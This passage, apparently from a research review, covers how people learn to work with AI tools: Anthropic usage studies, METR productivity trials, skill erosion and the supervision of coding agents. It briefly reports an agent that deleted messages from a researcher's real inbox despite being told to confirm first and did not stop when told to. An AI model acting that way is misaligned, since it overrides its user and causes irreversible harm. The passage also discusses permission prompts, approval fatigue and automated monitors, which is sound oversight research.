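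The study also ends at six months, where Anthropic's long-term group begins. About half of Copilot's use was looking up simple facts, which leaves less to learn than a long project does. Some people might have improved while others got worse, which the averages would not show. The results are a strong reason to doubt that ordinary use teaches most people much in the first few months, but they provide little evidence about a programmer in her second year with Claude.

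People seem to form habits very early in how they phrase requests. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed almost 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users from 2023 and 2024. Regular users kept bringing new tasks, but within about five sessions most had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request. Users who varied their phrasing more at the start kept using the chatbot for longer, which again suggests that the people who stay differ from those who leave. Users began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

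Copilot users also narrowed their use over time, trying 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. This may be efficient, but it leads towards Gans's abstention trap.

Anthropic has also followed its own employees over time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the same person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This comparison controls for fixed differences between people, which the March study could not do. But the tools were improving too, and an employee who produces more has not necessarily learned which output to trust. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so checking all of it is no longer a realistic way to learn.

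### What short training can do

Experiments on training avoid the problem of early adopters because the researchers decide who gets the training. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. Some had no AI, some could use it without training, and some could use it after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share of students who used the AI from 26% to 41%, and trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher, or roughly a third of a letter grade, than students who had access but no training. Access without training did not help. Training may have helped partly by persuading more students to try the AI, which would correct under-reliance without teaching anyone to spot errors.

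*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from an experiment with 388 employees at the clothing retailer Gap. One group learned to treat Microsoft's Copilot as a "thought partner" and go back and forth with it, much as Claude's long-term users do. The other learned the tool's basic features. The first group did better only among the highest-scoring documents. Even that result is uncertain, because one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, more people in one group failed to hand in a document, and document length affected the scores given by the AI grader.

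Checking may be the skill people need to practise. In a randomised experiment on learning a technical subject, Anand (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and verifying them predicted who gained most from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The experiment did not randomly assign this skill, so the finding doesn't show how people acquire it. A trial with experienced programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), also looked for an effect of hours spent with a coding tool but reached no clear answer.

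### Expertise in coding sessions

Anthropic's second study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looks at how well users know the task instead of how long they have used the tool. It covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

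Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a novice on this scale. An accountant who has never used Python may be an expert if she can state exactly which rules a script must apply to the accounts and notices the month-end case it gets wrong.

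A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as a passing test, saved code that matched the task or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as in trouble if there was clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| | Rated novice | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|
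| **All sessions:** verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| **All sessions:** at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| **Sessions in trouble:** verified success | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| **Sessions in trouble:** at least partial success | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| **Sessions in trouble:** failed, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

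These figures compare sessions of the same kind, on the same subject, of similar value and in the same month, and they separate software workers from everyone else. A session can go well and leave no hard evidence, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that most sessions failed.

Most of the benefit of expertise comes from reaching a working grasp of the subject. Moving from novice to intermediate raises verified success by about 13 points, and further expertise adds about 5 more. A marketing manager who wants a script to sort survey responses needs to know what a sensible result looks like, but she probably doesn't need a statistician's training. With that knowledge, she can see what to ask for next when something goes wrong, while a novice may have nothing to suggest and give up.

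A background in programming mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of software workers, and managers slightly outperformed software workers. Managers may be good at directing an agent because they are used to directing people. Anthropic also suggests that managers may simply be more likely to say when they get what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

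The same difficulty affects the ratings of expertise. A user who tells Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and passing tests also count as evidence of success. Some of the gap in verified success may therefore come from the scoring. Novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and it may take a user for an expert because the session went well. Rating expertise from the user's first message alone would be a useful check.

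### Time with Claude and knowledge of the task

Time since sign-up is easy to confuse with domain expertise, because people who joined early often had expertise too. A biologist who signed up in 2024 to analyse her own data has had two years of practice, but she could also partly answer the questions she brings to Claude. *Learning curves* would attribute her success to her time on Claude, while the coding study would attribute it to her knowledge of biology. Comparing the 4-point and 13-point gaps doesn't show which matters more, because the studies cover different products and define success differently.

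Anthropic could learn more by comparing how the same person does on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If a biologist does well with biology and badly with tax, her general skill with Claude is not enough to do well on an unfamiliar subject, but if she does almost as well with tax, it may be. Some users must appear more than once in the data, which covers 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people.

Using AI for a task also doesn't reliably give novices the working understanding they lack. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then did a follow-up without it. The assistant helped everyone, especially people with less education. Those who used it intensively did well on the main task even if they made little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard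 themselves.

### When a wrong answer counts as a success

Both of Anthropic's studies rate conversations using only the transcripts, so they can't measure whether a company used the code, a colleague later found a fault in it or anyone acted on the advice. A conversation in which the user accepts a wrong answer and thanks Claude may well count as a success. By this standard, many of the BCG consultants who recommended the wrong clothing brand would have had successful sessions, since they asked for a persuasive note and got one. So a higher success rate doesn't show that long-term or expert users are better calibrated, because they might only be better at getting what they ask for.

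This matters more for advice than for code, which a programmer can test and usually undo. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a trial programme that gave outside researchers access to usage data. In it, a Stanford team reports that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Legal and financial questions were prominent. People usually directed the work and adapted what Claude wrote, but a transcript can't show whether a lawyer or an accountant looked at it afterwards.

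Claude's judgements are also hard to check. Researchers see only totals, to protect privacy, and Anthropic says a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories without anyone noticing. For the coding study, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatic records of each session. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or changing code showed code changes in those records. This supports Claude's labels of what people were doing, but it doesn't test whether the code was right.

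The users are not typical either. Everyone in these two studies had chosen Claude, and the coding study leaves out automated use, which is a substantial share of activity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is independently studying similar Claude Code data, but it is looking at how much time the agent saves. To find out whether experienced users make fewer mistakes, researchers would need a record of what happened afterward, such as how much of the code was still in use a month later and how much somebody had to rewrite.

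## Experienced software developers

Programmers get better feedback on AI than most workers, because they can run the code it writes and see whether it works. They have more trouble telling whether AI saved them time. The nonprofit METR tested this in 2025 with developers who knew their projects very well. AI slowed them down, but they finished the trial believing it had sped them up.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

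In the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. They worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new code.

The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the developers earned $150 an hour and logged how long each task took. Because METR randomised tasks and not people, differences in skill between AI enthusiasts and other programmers don't distort the comparison,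 as they could in data on Claude's long-term users.

| | Change in time when METR allowed AI | For a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Economists' forecast** | −39% | 37 min |
| **Machine learning experts' forecast** | −38% | 37 min |
| **Developers' forecast beforehand** | −24% | 46 min |
| **Developers' estimate afterwards** | −20% | 48 min |
| **Measured result** | +19% | 71 min |

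The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. This makes it fairly clear that AI did not save these developers time on average, but the size of the slowdown is much less certain.

### What the developers could not see

Tests and reviewers gave these developers reliable feedback on their code, but not on whether AI saved them time. A developer who spends 71 minutes on a task with AI never finds out that it would have taken 60 minutes without it.

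The developers were careful about the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up what they accepted. Another developer typically reviewed each change before it entered the project, so the AI's mistakes mostly wasted time and rarely reached users. But the developers underestimated how long it would take to get usable code out of the AI. Recordings of their screens show that, with AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up. Prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output took more time than they saved.

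The developers could also tell a long task from a short one, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). METR calculated the slowdown from the developers' own time records. But each developer did only about 15 tasks, which took anything from minutes to hours, so none of them could easily have spotted a 19% difference. A team that wants to know whether AI saves it time would have to pool its records and do some tasks without AI for comparison.

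The developers may also have underestimated how long they spent working with AI because the work felt easier. Some said it was less tiring, though METR found no clear evidence that this contributed.

METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The trial was too small to confirm any one of these. METR also warned against applying the result to better models, or to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

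### Why METR has struggled to repeat the trial

Better models soon arrived, and METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain what went wrong with it. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks, often with agents such as Claude Code. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

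METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a pay cut to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

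Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 20% of her time overall. If she keeps two of those four out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 12.5%. Agents also made the time records less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. But a developer's report of a gap between two hours and 20 hours is easier to believe than a report of saving a fifth of an afternoon.

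Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project doesn't need one. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

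METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that these employees had learned from the first trial to discount their impressions, but they may have discounted them too much, or their work may have suited AI less well.

The newest design doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants can't hold back tasks under this design, but it shows only how much better one model is than another. METR's cleanest comparison with unaided work is still its early 2025 trial, which used models that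 are long out of date.

Speed-ups can also be estimated from a company's results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic in which METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and outsiders can't easily check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

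### How Anthropic's staff decide what to delegate

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they work with Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. It published the results that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean handing over work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a quick look.

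The interviews show how they chose. Most of their rules fit the earlier account of when a check pays, where p is the chance of an error, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of checking:

| Staff tend to delegate a task when | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| **The result is easy to verify** | Lower c |
| **Quality matters little**, as with throwaway research code | Lower L |
| **It is self-contained** | Lower p, because Claude needs to know less about the rest of the code |
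| **It is simple, but the engineer lacks the background** | Lower p, and the engineer is spared the reading |
| **It is faster to prompt than to do** | A real saving of time |
| **It is dull** | None on p, L or c |

The rule about prompting is the one that could have helped METR's developers. One engineer at Anthropic usually doesn't use Claude for tasks that take less than ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem", in which explaining the team's code to Claude takes longer than writing the change.

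On average, staff said that 44% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. It makes sense to want a model's help with dull tasks, but dullness is a poor reason to trust the model with them. People who find a task boring will probably find it boring to check as well, so errors may get through most easily in these tasks.

Anthropic suggests that good delegation may explain why its staff report gains while METR's developers slowed down. Its engineers said they kept for themselves the work that depends on a lot of unwritten knowledge, and METR's developers had plenty of such knowledge. But METR's developers were also free not to use AI, and the recordings show that they used it on about five in six of the tasks where they could, so freedom to choose didn't lead them to choose well. Nobody has tested whether Anthropic's staff choose better, since their gains are their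 own estimates, given under their own names to their employer, which makes Claude. Code changes merged per engineer per day rose by 67% when Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, but this doesn't measure the value of those changes.

### Handing over more

Many of the staff gave Claude harder work over time. One compared this to learning to trust Google Maps. At first he used it only for routes he didn't know, then for the last mile of routes he mostly knew, and now he follows it on his daily commute. Similarly, he first asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language he didn't know, but not in Python, which he knew.

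The comparison leaves out that a driver finds out within the hour whether her route worked, and a wrong turn delays her by a few minutes, while a flaw in software can stay hidden for months. The engineer also started with the language in which he was least able to see a mistake, so he may have learned less from his early successes than it seemed.

Records of Claude Code sessions also show that staff delegated more work to Claude. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took in a session without human input rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions that involved design or planning, which many engineers said they kept for themselves, rose from 1% to 10%. Claude improved over those months, so the extra trust may have been justified, but the records don't include error rates.

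Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. One engineer had not written a line of code in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These figures can't be compared with the survey's 0% to 20%, because an engineer may check every line Claude writes.

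Eight times as much code is also not eight times as much work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates the difference with a standard formula from economics:

gain in total output = (gain in code)^β,

where β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. The formula assumes that AI helps with nothing else. If β is a half, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. AI may also write longer code to do the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many lines, which is a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the real gain in code is about 4.4 and the gain in output about 2.1. Kwa settles on 2.5 or so, and notes that others at METR disagree. In March 2026 the median estimate by Anthropic's own staff was 4. They may be overestimating again, or AI may be helping them with more than code.

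Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The extra work for reviewers offset part of the time that agents saved for the people writing code.

### Inside or outside one's own expertise

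Anthropic's engineers disagree about whether to use Claude for work they know well. Some prefer to use it for unfamiliar tasks peripheral to their jobs, where it saves them the most time. Others keep to familiar work, where they can verify what it produces.

The best argument for caution came from a security engineer, who said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", as a very talented junior engineer might. Only someone with security experience and judgement would have recognised the problem, because the solution worked and no test would have failed.

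METR's first trial supports the other side. AI slowed its developers more on the tasks they knew best, and several said that their experience left little for AI to add. AI therefore seems to save the most time where the user is least able to check it. Suppose that 5% of Claude's changes contain a serious fault. An expert who catches 80% of these faults misses one per 100 changes, while a newcomer who catches 20% misses four. The time saved probably justifies the three extra faults in charts for an internal report, but not in code that checks passwords, where a fault would do much more harm.

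Few people have to supervise AI the same way on every task. One engineer directs Claude firmly in areas he knows, telling it what to track down. In other areas he asks it to act as the expert and set out the options, which works only if he can judge them. In Anthropic's usage data, people with a working grasp of the subject did much better than novices, and an engineer working slightly outside his field usually has that grasp.

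Planning also seems to help with unfamiliar code. In the small study *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026), one participant began giving the AI instructions almost immediately, let it write most of the code and failed to finish the task. Another first broke the task into steps, worked through them with the AI and did very well. This compares only two people, who may have differed in ability as well as method.

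### The supervision paradox

Engineers can check Claude's work because they spent years writing and debugging code by hand. If Claude does most of the writing and debugging, they may lose the skills they need to supervise it, and newcomers may never learn them. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision".

Anthropic's staff describe how using Claude might erode their skills. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and learns how the system fits together. Claude often goes straight to the bug, so the engineer fixes it but learns much less. One employee worried less about losing the ability to write code than about losing the ability to use AI safely. Some now occasionally do a task by hand to stay in practice, even when they know Claude could do it.

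Others see little to worry about. One admitted that his skills were fading but thought they would come back if he needed them. Another compared the change to linked lists, a basic way of storing data that he had to learn but that newer programming languages handle automatically. A third made a similar comparison but said that most engineers lost a deep understanding of how a computer handles memory when they moved to such languages. Programmers rarely have to check what those languages do automatically, because the results are predictable, but they still have to check an AI model's code, so coding skills stay valuable for longer.

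The paradox combines the claims that experts lose skills they have and that learners fail to gain new ones. Research on doctors is relevant to the first claim, and a randomised trial with programmers tested the second.

### Learning a new library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote code to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

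The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz. The group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but its figure of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz comes to just over 15%. The gap is statistically significant either way. It was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill that a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how Trio code fails.

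The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while nobody with AI did.

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic's summary describes them as "mostly junior". Scores were lower with AI at every level of experience. The groups are small, but the results suggest that a senior engineer who learns a new tool through AI may also end up unable to debug it.

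How people used the assistant went with large differences in what they learned. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood** | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| **Asked for code and explanations together** | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
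| **Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves** | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| **Had AI write everything** | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| **Began with questions, then handed over the coding** | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| **Had AI find and fix the errors repeatedly** | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, but they scored 26 points higher and did about as well as people without AI. The group that did worst, made up of four participants, was also the slowest. They were busy throughout and asked the assistant many questions, but they asked it to solve their problems rather than explain them.

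Participants chose how to use the assistant, so better or more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The 86% figure also comes from only two people. A trial that told some participants to ask for explanations and others to delegate would show whether the habit itself helps. Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz minutes after the task, so it may be a poor measure of what people would know after a month of using Trio. The researchers expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant did, because using an agent takes even less thought.

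### From a quiz to catching mistakes

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) used a task closer to supervising an AI than a quiz on Trio is. Novices built an application, some with unrestricted use of AI. The researchers then removed the code that made the program wait for data and undo a failed change, so it still seemed to work under ideal conditions. Novices who had used AI freely tended to look for the fault in the buttons and other visible parts of the application, but it was in the code that fetched the data. Their code had worked the first time, and they had never needed to learn how that part functioned.

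The same pattern appears outside programming tasks set by researchers. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked AI for help more often when asking was easy, and those who asked did worse once they had to work alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly, except those who had reached elite competitions. Elite competitors may use AI to add to their practice, or it may be that only people who use it this way reach that level. In both studies, people chose how much to use AI, and those who were already struggling may have used it more.

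None of this proves that AI is eroding programmers' skills across the industry, which would be hard to establish. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), companies' usage records cover millions of people but show them using skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure learning but only in small groups. A record of successful Claude Code sessions would look the same whether the users were still learning or had stopped.

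### Questions that no longer reach senior staff

Engineers have also learned by asking each other. One Anthropic employee now asks more questions but takes 80% to 90% of them to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came to him less often, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster. Nearly everyone at the company uses AI, but about half of those interviewed said that collaboration in their team hadn't changed.

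The juniors may lose little by having an AI answer their questions. In the Trio trial, people who asked an AI to explain concepts learned about as much as people who worked alone. But the trial had no group with a human teacher, and a good teacher does more than answer questions. A colleague who is asked how to speed up a database query may ask why the program needs the query at all, or remember that the same idea caused a failure two years earlier. Claude can also ask why the query is needed, but it won't know about the earlier failure unless someone wrote it down.

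Seniors also lose a way of learning what juniors don't understand, which they used to pick up from juniors' questions. Formal approval of juniors' code keeps some contact between them, but it starts after the junior has settled on a solution. The senior then has to work out what the junior knows from the finished code, which is very little help if Claude wrote it.

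## Approving and interrupting a coding agent

A coding agent runs commands, changes files and sends data over the network while it works, so users have to supervise its actions as well as its code. A reviewer can reject finished code before anyone uses it, but a command that deletes a database does its damage at once, and the code the agent hands over may show no sign of it.

Users can supervise a coding agent by approving each action beforehand. Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can also let the agent work, watch it and interrupt when something looks wrong. Watching requires far fewer decisions, but the user has to notice the problem in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety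 researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Most developers combine approving and interrupting with other kinds of supervision. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also set limits on the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the result.

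### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

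People who give the agent more freedom also interrupt it more. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to correct it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have a better sense of when they need to step in. If so, they have shifted their attention from harmless commands to those where a mistake is more likely.

The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the change in method could produce the whole rise. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. The overall rate would be 5% if 20% of turns ran without approval and 9% if 40% did, even though no user had become better at noticing mistakes.

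Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people finding the setting. Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

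The number of interruptions is a poor measure of supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise among its customers as encouraging. Both may be, but if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, the count alone doesn't show whether people are supervising well. A study would also need to count the mistakes that users let through. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening, which is worrying only if those turns went badly.

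*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against its output in 45.7%, often with a correction or a report that something had failed. Much of their supervision therefore came after the agent had acted, when they could still fix bad code but could not recover a deleted file that had no copy.

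In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

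The survey relies on developers' own reports, and developers who give an agent more freedom aren't necessarily more experienced with it. Still, if people who delegate more were compensating by choosing better what to pay attention to, the survey should have shown some sign of it.

### Most actions can be undone

The February study also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents in products that other companies build on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

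Claude made these judgements from the context of each call. Anthropic checked some by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but that it sometimes judged that a person was involved when nobody was. The true share is therefore probably below 73%. But a customer's staff may review work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. One would expect careful users to be more involved in complex tasks. The most likely explanation is that these tasks take more steps. Participants in Yan's experiment, who approved 18 actions each, took about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, approving every action would take 80 seconds for a job with ten actions and almost four and a half hours for one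 with 2,000. Experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also assign complex tasks more often, but Anthropic couldn't measure experience in this part of its data.

Complex tasks are not necessarily high-stakes, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. A one-line edit to a payment system may charge thousands of customers twice, while a compiler that fails its tests harms nobody. The agent may also make up for some of the missing supervision. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. But an agent can ask only about problems it has recognised, and Baumann and colleagues found that the agents in their logs rarely asked.

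### Approval fatigue

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It allows most of them and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user wanted. In October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

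Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that manual approval had become a habit, since users approved 97% of permission prompts. Researchers call it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to a long series of requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found many examples of it in interviews with 18 software practitioners. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In a follow-up survey, about a third of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

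An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. The 39% rejection rate for plans Claude presented before starting work is more informative. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, and changing it can change everything that follows, whereas a permission prompt usually covers one small step and often shows only a line of code. The two rates still can't be compared directly as measures of vigilance, since a user can reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach.

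Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and without an automated check, those users would have had no check on the agent's actions.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

To measure vigilance directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic tested the automated check on the same commands.

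The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which allows a full count:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

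Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop in the testers' rate, if those who saw the command late were otherwise similar to those who saw it early.

### What a weak check is worth

A check saves more than it costs when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the cost of the check. The experiment gives a value for d. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause a $20,000 loss. Over 1,000 prompts, the expected loss without checks is $2,000. A developer who costs $90 an hour and spends eight seconds on each prompt uses $200 worth of time.

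| Reviewer | Share caught | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester, early in a session** | 17% | $340 | $1,660 |
| **Tester, on average** | 13.6% | $272 | $1,728 |
| **Tester, after 50 or more prompts** | 5% | $100 | $1,900 |
| **Automated check** | 89% | $1,780 | $220 |

On average, the human check saves more than it costs, avoiding $272 of losses for $200 of the developer's time. But it leaves 86% of the expected loss in place, so a manager who asks only whether the approvals are worth the developer's time may wrongly believe the company is protected. After 50 prompts, the check no longer saves more than it costs, though a developer who reads at the same speed still spends just as long on it.

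Adding the testers' review to the automated check would cost the same $200 but avoid only about another $11 of loss. These amounts depend on invented figures for p and L, but the share of the loss that remains does not.

### Objections to the experiment

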